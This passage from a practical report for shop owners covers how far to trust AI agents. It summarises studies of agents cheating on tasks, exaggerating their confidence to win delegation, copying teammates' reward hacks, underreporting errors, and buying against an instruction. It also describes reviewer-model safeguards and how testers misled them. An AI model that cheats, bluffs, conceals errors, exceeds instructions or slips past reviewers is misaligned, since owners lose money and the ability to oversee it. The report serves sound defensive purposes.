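Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to measure cheating, so these rates don't show how often an agent would fail in a shop, where an ordinary refund may offer no shortcut. The rates are also imprecise. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

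An agent that cheats can make its owner overconfident because it looks more capable than it is. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every attempt. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% when passes that involved cheating were excluded. Someone who looked only at the passes would have overestimated the models' honest success rate by more than half.

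Auditors can miss cheating as well. According to Kouremetis, an earlier audit of a cybersecurity benchmark found cheating in 3.4% of successful attempts, while the new audit found it in 37.1%. The two audits covered different models, so better detection may not explain the whole gap. AISI treats its own counts as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the records may miss some cases. If specialists can miss cheating they are looking for, an owner who skims a summary will probably miss most of it.

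### When an agent gains by sounding sure

An owner could ask her agent how confident it is and delegate only when it reports high confidence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) describes an agent that earns a fee each time the user delegates, which gives it a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

In their model, a user can do a task herself at a cost of e, or pay an agent a smaller fee, c, to try it. A finished task is worth r. She should delegate if

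P(success) > 1 − (e − c)/r

Suppose an owner has a task worth $100, which she can do herself using $40 of her time or delegate to an agent for a $10 fee. She does better by delegating if the agent's chance of success is above 70%. The agent knows this chance and reports it as high or low. It receives the fee even if it fails, but it may then lose future work.

Arghal and colleagues prove that in a two-round version of this game, users can't count on honest reports. Suppose the user believed that the agent always reported its confidence honestly. If the agent reported high confidence and then failed, she would blame bad luck and trust it as much as before. Bluffing would then earn a fee without reducing her trust, so a fee-seeking agent would bluff.

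The researchers put a language model in the agent's position and gave it its chance of success on each task, so misjudging the odds could not explain any overstatement. The model reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail. If an owner's jobs were split evenly between the two kinds, 36% of the jobs reported with high confidence would be ones the model would probably fail.

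In a second test, the model judged its own chances of answering real mathematics questions correctly. It was already overconfident outside the game, where its confidence averaged 82% but it got 73% of the answers right. In the game, the gap grew from about 10 points to 19. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game but only 74% of the time in it.

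Arghal and colleagues calculate that the exaggeration in the first test would eliminate 68% of what users could gain by delegating. Most of that loss would remain even if users knew exactly how the model exaggerated. An owner can correct for an agent that always adds ten points to its confidence, but not for one that describes good and bad bets in the same way, because she can't tell from its reports which bets are good.

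These tests used formulas to simulate users, and the game gave the model a direct financial incentive to bluff, which most shop agents don't have. Arghal and colleagues argue that training models on human feedback could unintentionally create a similar incentive. Their experiment doesn't test that, but the overconfidence outside the game suggests that an owner should discount a model's stated confidence even when it has no incentive to bluff.

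### Why misreporting hurts a sole owner most

A sole owner has no colleagues who might notice an agent's mistakes, so she may have only the agent's own account of its work unless she sets up an independent check.

Suppose an agent errs on a share e of tasks and admits to a share d of those errors, which the owner then fixes. She catches a share c of the rest. The failure rate is

q = e(1 − d)(1 − c)

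Suppose an owner is choosing between two agents and would catch one in ten of the errors that either agent doesn't report. The first errs on 2% of refunds and reports 90% of its errors, so q, the chance of an uncaught error on a refund, is 0.18%. The second errs on 1% but reports 10% of its errors, so q is 0.81%. If she saves $20 on each success and loses $5,000 on each uncaught error, she gains about $11 a refund with the first agent and loses about $21 with the second.

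She would probably choose the second agent, because over 1,000 refunds she would learn of about two of its errors and about 18 of the first agent's. The first agent is better, but it would seem to make nine times as many errors. If a retailer had the same gains and losses per task, and its staff caught six in ten of the errors the agent didn't admit, it would make about $2 a task from the second agent.

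An agent can report only the errors it detects, so a low d doesn't necessarily mean that it is concealing errors. An agent that misreads the returns policy will report every wrong refund as correct. This distorts the owner's estimate as much as concealment would, but better reporting won't fix it because the agent hasn't detected the errors.

### Choosing and instructing an agent

Models differ so much in how often they cheat that an owner can avoid some of it by choosing well. The brand alone is a poor guide, because rates vary between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of Gray Swan's runs and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. But an owner who buys a shop agent from a software vendor may not know which model it runs on.

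Instructions also help, but not reliably. Kouremetis repeated the cybersecurity tasks with an instruction to solve them legitimately, and then with a stricter one that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% of attempts without either instruction to 8.5% with the stricter one. However, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Models also searched the web for answers less and probed the test's own computer systems more, so banning one shortcut may lead an agent to look for another.

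The clothing seller could similarly tell her agent to end every report with a list of anything it skipped, changed or could not find. That one-sentence instruction might have revealed the competitor whose website was down. But if the agent ignores it, she will get a report with nothing on the list, which looks the same as the report she would get if the job had gone perfectly.

A model's cheating rate can also change with what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that had passed. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit also carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70%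 of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one.

These tasks had automatic checks that agents could game, which many shop tasks lack. But if an owner's pricing, stock and refund agents share one log, they could cheat far more than any of them would alone. If the owner finds a bad shortcut in the log, deleting the entry is probably safer than marking it as wrong and leaving it for the other agents to read.

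## Which kinds of feedback bring trust closer to the facts?

If an agent's own reports can mislead its owner, she needs another way to find out how often it fails. Feedback can change what she believes about the agent, how much she relies on it and how well the business does, but these don't always change together. The woman who sells outdoor clothing could learn that her agent answers 5% of customers' questions incorrectly and keep using it because she is busy. Or she could take over the job herself and make more mistakes than the agent did.

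### Watching an agent succeed and fail

The 240 people who chose between an AI's answers and their own in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues had much better feedback than most owners get. After each of 30 decisions, they saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. The researchers compared these estimates with a standard rule for learning from experience. Suppose a person believes that the AI succeeds with probability p, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already watched it do S tasks. After c successes and f failures, she should believe that its chance of success is

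(S × p + c)/(S + c + f)

If she starts at 80% with an S of 10, one failure should lower her estimate to 8/11, or about 73%. On average, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required, which would leave her at about 76%.

That average combines two very different responses. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the data and found that people left their estimate unchanged 67% of the time after seeing a result. When they did change it, they moved it about 95% as far as the rule required. They were more likely to change it when the result surprised them. In some of the unchanged cases, people may have shifted their view slightly and not bothered to report it. But if people mostly leave their estimates alone, an owner might benefit more from setting a fixed day each month to revise hers than from seeing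 more results.

### When nobody reveals the right answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much people learn without being told the right answer. In one experiment, students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. Many then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. In the fifth, it tried to talk every student out of a correct answer that they had been about 95% sure of.

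The researchers randomly chose which students learned the right answer after each discussion. The table shows how many gave in to the assistant on the fifth question.

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn the right answers | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers relied much less on an assistant with a bad record. The others did not reliably distinguish between the two assistants, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.

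Students' reliance on an assistant also did not match their beliefs about its accuracy. In an earlier experiment without feedback, they rated the assistant that was always wrong as making more mistakes than the one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but it persuaded them about as often (89% of the time, compared with 90%).

Feedback also made students more likely to let the assistant talk them out of a correct answer. Two-thirds of those who had seen it get four questions right did so, compared with 38% of those who hadn't learned whether its answers were right. Feedback led people to rely on the assistant's record without teaching them that four successes prove little.

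Most shop agents aren't instructed to argue for wrong answers, and the students had little to lose. But a shop owner's feedback is usually closer to the bottom row of the table. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on real decisions often comes late or reflects several causes. If the agent cuts the price of a parka during cold weather and sales rise, the owner can't easily tell whether the price or the weather caused the increase.

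### Mistakes that look stupid

Feedback can also make people trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge an AI much as they would judge a person. Someone who gets an easy sum wrong is probably bad at mathematics, so people take an AI's failure on an easy task as strong evidence that it is bad at harder ones too.

People can be wrong to assume that an AI will find the same problems hard that they do. In one study, researchers gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5, a model from 2023. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and it did about as well on the problems people found hard as on those they found easy. But when 911 participants predicted its results, they expected it to do better on the problems that people found easy, and they lost more confidence in it when it failed one of those.

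Even a lot of feedback did not fully correct this. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI succeeded on 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people succeeded on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the researchers gave the AI a name and a humanlike manner, 55% of participants settled on that policy, while 34% gave the AI everything. When they presented it as a "black box", 73% split the work this way and 15% gave the AI everything. The clothing seller might make the same mistake if her agent drafts an excellent supplier contract and she concludes that it can also count stock.

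Dreyfuss and Raux found overcorrection outside the laboratory as well. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the mistaken answers were equally useless, but some mistakes were more understandable than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. The less understandable mistakes lowered parents' estimates of the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the others did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen the less understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen the more understandable ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so many of these parents may have turned down a good tool.

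This resembles what psychologists call algorithm aversion, in which people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make even a small mistake that they would forgive in a human adviser.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues found a much weaker reaction in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026). They had 577 people watch an AI attempt ten diagrams. The AI failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

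Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the AI's success rate had stayed the same, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. People seem to have undervalued the AI, especially when it was good, and to have reacted too little to additional failures. They had to write the instructions themselves, and some may have bid low because they doubted their ability to do so.

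An owner could make both mistakes with the same agent. She might stop using it after one bizarre email to a customer, but barely react if it gets slightly more refunds wrong each month.

### Practising on deliberate failures

Real failures may be too rare to learn from, but an owner can practise on artificial ones. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 23 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, and about half also saw it miss two of ten faults during training.

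In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to respond in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%, so experiencing one real failure had been about as effective as the training.

But the training did little to protect students against false diagnoses. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training instead. Those participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch more closely for faults that the aid had missed. Checking didn't always expose the error, since a fifth of the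 students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong.

The clothing seller could ask a friend to put 20 wrong refunds into a copy of her records, then see how many she finds. If she finds eight, she catches about four in ten, and she could use that rate to estimate how many of the agent's errors she misses. But this exercise won't help her notice a stock order that the agent never placed, so she would need to practise on missing orders too. She would probably also need to repeat the practice. The students took their test on the same day as their training, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last for months.

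### Confidence scores and explanations

Agents can also display a confidence level with each answer. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 participants to judge whether people in photographs were over 21. For half of the photographs, some participants also saw an AI's percentage estimate of the chance that the person was over 21. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that these estimates were well calibrated, and they told the participants so.

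Seeing the estimates raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. But 68% of the people who saw them would have done better by copying the AI every time. Zhang and colleagues, cited in *The Belief Update Gate*, likewise found that confidence displays can help people calibrate their trust but don't guarantee that the person and the AI perform better together.

An owner is unlikely to get percentages as reliable as these. Arghal and colleagues tested a language model on mathematics and found it overconfident even before they introduced an incentive to exaggerate. A vendor's confidence score is useful only if someone has checked it against actual results, preferably on work like the owner's.

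Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In one of three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people became more accurate when they saw the AI's prediction, but adding an explanation raised only their confidence. On questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, however, people who read explanations were the most likely both to accept the AI's correct answers and to reject its wrong ones. Explanations may help more when the reader can check each step, as with an argument about a returns policy.

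### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to make people think for themselves before they follow the AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 people who were choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People were less likely to follow wrong advice with these designs than when they were only shown an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

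More recent evidence suggests that writing down an answer first offers limited protection. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, all the students wrote down their answers and rated their confidence before the assistant argued with them. Without feedback, between 38% and 48% still gave up a correct answer they had been nearly sure of. The experiments had no group that skipped this step, so writing an answer down may have helped somewhat.

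An owner can work out a small sample of refunds herself before she looks at what the agent paid. Doing this for every refund would defeat the purpose of delegating. Deciding first what a customer should get will make it harder for her to persuade herself that the agent's figure looks about right.

### Knowing how good you are yourself

Caplin and colleagues also examined whether people who judge their own ability accurately gain more from AI. They measured each person's accuracy and confidence on photographs without AI. About 80% were overconfident, and confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points on average. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 1.4 points from the AI. People who were both poor at the task and well calibrated gained the most, nearly 10 points.

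Overconfident people did relatively badly when the AI was right, probably because they overrode it, and underconfident people did relatively badly when the AI was wrong. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a similar result from He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, who found in a study of 249 people that those who overestimated their competence tended to ignore AI advice they should have taken.

The same pattern appears among experts, but the evidence is weaker. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed data on 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. Their accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better improved by about half a point more, but this association was not statistically significant in several of Martin's checks.

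Neither study shows that teaching people to judge themselves better would help them use AI. The researchers measured calibration but didn't train it, and well-calibrated people may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they work. Caplin and colleagues cite evidence that training can improve calibration, sometimes in less than an hour, so it would be fairly easy to test whether such training also improves people's use of AI.

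This research gives the clothing seller a reason to check her own past work too. If she got 3% of refunds wrong before she had an agent, an agent that gets 1% wrong is an improvement, provided its mistakes are no more expensive. If she doesn't know her own error rate, she may judge the agent as if she had never got a refund wrong herself.

### What entrepreneurs do with bad news

Some entrepreneurs ignore even clear and accurate feedback. The economist Thomas Åstebro studied Canadian inventors who had paid a small fee for experts to assess their inventions. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that only five of the 411 inventions with the lowest grade reached the market, and none succeeded. Yet when the experts judged a project hopeless, 47% of inventors carried on, and on average they doubled their losses before giving up.

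The advice was still useful, since about half of the inventors stopped. Some of the others may have enjoyed inventing enough to accept the cost. But the inventors had asked for an expert opinion and got a clear one. Feedback on an agent is usually much less clear, and an owner who has spent weeks setting hers up can easily blame a failure on an unusual customer.

Teaching entrepreneurs how to use feedback may work better than giving them more of it. Camuffo and colleagues (2020), in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, gave the founders of 116 Italian startups ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market. They also taught the founders of a randomly chosen half of the startups to state why their idea should succeed, derive predictions from that theory and test them rigorously. Over about a year, these startups performed better than the others and were more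 likely to switch to a different idea.

A larger 2024 study by Camuffo and colleagues combined four randomised trials covering 759 firms. Founders with the scientific training were more likely to abandon their idea. They also tended to make a few major changes of direction, while others made none or kept changing. This suggests the training helped them act on bad news without reacting to every setback.

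These trials concerned business ideas, not AI agents, and the founders had ten sessions with a trainer, which is more support than most small operators have. But an owner can easily apply the same method to an agent by writing down, before she sees any results, how often she expects it to fail and which result would make her stop using it.

### Keeping a delegation log

Suppose the clothing seller lets her agent answer ten customer questions a day. Each good answer saves her six minutes, worth $4, and each bad one costs her $100 in returns and lost business. Delegating saves her money if the agent answers fewer than 4 in 104 questions badly, or about 3.8%. She could keep a log as follows.

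1. Before she starts, she writes down her forecast. She expects the agent to get 1% of the questions wrong, which would earn her about $3 a question.
2. Every evening, she uses a random-number generator to pick two of that day's ten questions. If she picked the replies that looked odd, she would overestimate the failure rate, and if she let the agent pick, she might underestimate it.
3. She writes her own answer to each question, using her stock records and returns policy, and only then reads the agent's reply. She records whether it was right.
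4. She keeps complaints and other failures she comes across on a separate page, because they aren't part of the random sample.

Suppose the agent really gets 5% of the questions wrong, so that she loses $1.20 a question on average. The chance that n random audits will find at least one failure is

1 − 0.95^n

| Random audits | Chance of finding a failure if the rate is 5% | Chance if the rate is 1% |
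|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% |
| 130 | 99.9% | 73% |

She needs 59 audits, or about a month, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, assuming she recognises every failure she audits. If she recognises only four in ten, she needs 149.

But she can't conclude from one failure that the rate is 5%, because exactly one failure in 59 audits is about twice as likely at a rate of 1% as at 5%. To tell the two rates apart, she could do 130 audits and decide in advance to take the job back if she finds four or more failures. She has an 89% chance of finding that many if the rate is 5%, and a 4% chance if it is 1%. At three minutes each, the audits would take 6.5 hours of her time over about two months, worth $260.

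Suppose she finds six failures in the 130 audits, when her forecast implied one or two. Forecasters often score themselves with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where a failure counts as 1, a success counts as 0, and lower scores are better. Her forecast of 1% scores 0.0453, and a forecast of 5% would have scored 0.0440. The scores are close because most of the tasks were successes, which both forecasts predicted well. She would learn more by comparing how likely six failures would be under each forecast. They are about 94 times as likely if the failure rate is 5% as if it is 1%.

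She can update her estimate with the learning rule from the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. If she gave her original forecast the weight of ten observed tasks, she should now put the failure rate at (0.1 + 6)/140, or about 4.4%. That is above her limit of 3.8%, so she should take the job back or fix the agent. If she adjusted her estimate only half as far, as people did on average in that experiment, she would put the rate at 2.7% and keep losing money. She should therefore choose the limit of four failures before she starts.

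The log suits frequent jobs whose failures do fairly little harm. For refunds, she can tolerate a failure rate of only about 0.4%, so she would need around 750 clean audits, which would take a year at two a day. The log would be useless for a winter stock order that the agent places once a year. She could instead have the agent draft orders for past seasons, without showing it what sold, and compare the drafts with her sales.

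The log can also protect her from overcorrecting. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 1%. There is still about a one in ten chance that one of the first ten audits finds a failure, which would make the failure rate in the log 10%. If she then gives up on the agent, she loses about $890 a month in savings.

Whether giving up would be an overreaction depends on how much she knew beforehand. If she gave her forecast the same weight as results from ten tasks, her new estimate should be 5.5%, and she has good reason to worry. If she gave it the same weight as results from 100 tasks, because she had tested the agent on old questions, her new estimate should be only 1.8%.

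In either case, she can audit all ten questions a day for the next 12 days and reach 130 audits much sooner. The extra audits cost $240 of her time. If the agent does fail on 5% of questions, she also loses about $144 on average by keeping it on for those 12 days. The total, about $384, is less than half of what she would lose in a month by giving up a good agent.

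## Which safeguards limit the losses when trust is misplaced?

The woman who sells outdoor clothing can use a delegation log to correct her estimate of the failure rate, q, but only if she keeps updating it and acts on the results. A limit on how much her agent can refund reduces her losses when that estimate is wrong, even if she isn't monitoring the agent and feels certain it won't fail.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise software agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned work with the agent, watched it as it ran and reviewed the results afterwards. Only the limits set in advance keep working when nobody is paying attention, which is most of the time in a one-person business.

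### Spending caps

When a success saves $20 and an uncaught failure costs $5,000, delegating pays only if q, the chance of an uncaught failure, is below 0.4%. Capping the loss from any failure at $200 raises that threshold to 20/220, or about 9%. An owner who believes that q is 0.1% when it is really 1% would lose an average of about $30 a task without the cap. With it, she would gain at least $17.80 a task on average, so delegating would pay even though she still overestimates the agent's reliability.

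However, a $200 cap on each action doesn't limit every failure to $200, because an agent can repeat an action. Twenty-five wrong refunds of $200 cost $5,000. She also needs a daily cap of, say, $600, after which the agent stops until she restarts it. If every failure used up the whole $600, the threshold would be 20/620, or 3.2%, and she would gain $13.80 a task at a failure rate of 1%. If the cap reset each morning without a restart, an error that she overlooked for nine days could cost $5,400.

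The daily cap also makes her much less likely to run out of cash. Two $5,000 failures would empty an account holding $6,000, but it would take ten failures at $600 each. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of ten failures in her first 200 tasks is less than one in 10,000.

Caps on payments don't stop small errors. An agent that adds $12 to each of ten refunds a day costs a shop owner $3,600 a month without reaching the caps. Caps don't cover pricing either, because selling a $250 coat for $25 isn't a payment. Selling 22 of those coats at $25 would cost her $4,950, but shop software that refuses any price below $200 would limit the loss to $1,100.

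Operators should set an agent's limits in the payment processor, bank or shop software, not just in its instructions, which it may ignore. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* recommends giving the agent a separate bank account with a limited balance. If that account has no overdraft, the agent can't spend more than the balance, no matter what it misunderstands.

### Narrow credentials

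Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. It can do this because the person authorised it to use the account weeks earlier, and it still has a valid access token, a credential that the retailer's system accepts as evidence of identity or authority. The retailer can't see the person's instruction not to buy.

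Giving an agent an access token that covers one job and expires when the job ends would be safer than giving it broader or longer-lasting access. *Computer-Use Agents*, an online book for practitioners, recommends such tokens. It also recommends listing the websites the agent may visit and having software enforce the list, instead of relying on the agent's judgment.

The clothing seller's refund agent needs to read orders and issue refunds, but not to change prices, delete products or export her customer list. A credential may permit more than its owner thinks, like the PocketOS token that was meant for managing web addresses. She could test hers by trying to delete a dummy product with it. If the deletion works, the credential is too broad.

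A one-time virtual card limits an agent to a single purchase, and it also caps spending if the issuer limits the amount. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the payments company Stripe already uses such cards to complete agents' purchases, though merchants say they cost more to accept. Giving an agent an ordinary card number is riskier and may not work. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that shop this way, although agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

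### Drafts and delays

Some harmful actions cost no money, such as sending a rude email to 3,000 customers. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that payments, deletions, permission changes and outgoing messages should each be assigned a kind of oversight, though not necessarily the same one. It recommends showing the user a plan before consequential work begins, and asking for confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or unusual.

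If the agent only drafts a decision, the owner has a chance to correct it before it becomes costly. For example, the agent can prepare the winter stock order and leave her to send it. A delay can also help, but only if someone checks the decision before it takes effect. If price changes go live at nine in the morning, when she is at her desk, she has a chance to notice a coat mispriced at $25 before many people buy it.

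Drafts protect a small operator only if she reads them carefully, so she should use them sparingly. Claude Code's users push back on plans far more often than on permission prompts, so she would probably read one draft of a season's order more carefully than a stream of small requests.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four oversight strategies with 48 people who supervised agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not help people as much in stopping a problematic action once it appeared. No strategy scored best on every participant rating.

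Plans therefore seem to work mainly by preventing trouble, as caps do, rather than by making people better at catching it. With only 48 participants, though, the study could have missed a moderate improvement. Chen and colleagues also found that intervention depended partly on whether people could tell that a risky moment called for their judgment. A request headed "Refund above $200 to a new card" would make that much clearer than "Process today's returns?"

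### Backups and outside records

A backup protects the owner only if the agent can't reach it, as PocketOS discovered. The clothing seller should keep a daily copy in an account whose password the agent doesn't have, and occasionally test that it can be restored. She would then lose at most a day's changes, though a backup can't recover money or unsend an email.

She also needs a way to check results without relying on the agent's report. She can compare the refunds on her payment processor's statement with the parcels that customers have sent back. If there are 31 refunds and 27 parcels, she has four refunds to look into. Kiplinger also suggests turning on real-time alerts for the agent's account. With these, she would learn about a burst of payments before the weekly count.

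Software may eventually do more of this checking. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitoring systems can find consequential choices that an agent did not report to its user, and locate evidence that the user can check. These choices include assumptions the agent made because its instructions were incomplete. With a good monitor, the clothing seller could have learned that her agent had matched two competitors' prices instead of three.

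### A second model that reviews each action

Automated review has a second AI model approve or block the agent's actions. Anthropic describes how this works in its coding agent, Claude Code:

1. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect and undo later.
2. The second model quickly gives a yes-or-no verdict on everything else, with instructions to block if in doubt.
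3. If the verdict is to block, the model looks at the action again, this time reasoning through it, and makes the final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

The model has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions, including destroying data or sending it outside the company, weakening security, using credentials the agent went looking for, and skipping safety checks on shared systems. In one case adapted from Anthropic's records, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The rules block this because the job could have belonged to someone else.

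The reviewing model is given the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also isn't given what the agent has looked up. This works well for computer commands but less well for a shop. A reviewer built this way might stop the agent from deleting customer records, but it couldn't tell whether a $62 refund was correct because it wouldn't have the order.

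In Anthropic's tests, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a newer model may do better.

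OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of a typical 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted workspace where the agent may act freely. A second agent reviewed the other 720, which the user would otherwise have been asked about, and denied seven. The coding agent found a safer alternative for four of those and asked the user about the remaining three.

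In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of the actions that went too far. But testers also managed to mislead it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee. Actions inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer, so the boundary matters as much as the reviewer does. If a shop owner put all refunds under $200 inside the boundary, for example, none of them would be reviewed.

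### Automated review in real use

Anthropic compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with those that used automated review. Another model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher, from actions the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

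These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from customers who let the company use their data, so they are not failure rates for ordinary work. Suppose the system had flagged 100 of every 10,000 sessions with manual approval and 300 of every 10,000 with automated review. Manual approval would then have been slightly safer, with about six seriously harmful sessions per 10,000 compared with seven under automated review. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of sessions flagged in each group.

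Users also chose how to approve actions, so some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic still advises for high-stakes changes to live systems. But the result agrees with Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, in which people and the automated reviewer judged the same commands. Together, the two findings suggest that automated review is likely safer than the way most people click through prompts, though not necessarily safer than reading them carefully.

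### Promises to customers

The business is likely to be responsible in most disputes over what an agent told a customer. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website wrongly suggested that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after booking.

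According to Law360, Air Canada in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which the tribunal rejected. According to Thompson's *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024), the tribunal found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. Business Law Today points out that this was not a court decision, but the tribunal's reasoning is easy to apply to a shop. The tribunal held that a customer can't be expected to check one part of a website against another.

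Spending caps give little protection against promises an agent makes to customers. If the clothing seller's agent tells 30 customers that they can return worn jackets for a full refund of $250, she may owe them $7,500. The cap would stop the agent from paying, but it wouldn't cancel the debt. She could have the agent copy answers about returns word for word from her policy and save as a draft any message that promises money or an exception.

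### Purchases that go wrong

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that US law can't hold an agent responsible, so someone else has to bear the loss from a bad purchase. At present that will often be the owner. Kiplinger quotes Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, as saying that banks hold customers responsible for purchases made by an agent they authorised to act.

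This may change. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney wants AI providers to bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. It also notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents authorised to act for users to record their actions in real time. But Fortune's article argues that records alone may not settle a dispute. In the shirt example, the retailer, the payment service and the AI provider could each have accurate records that don't link the charge to the instruction not to buy.

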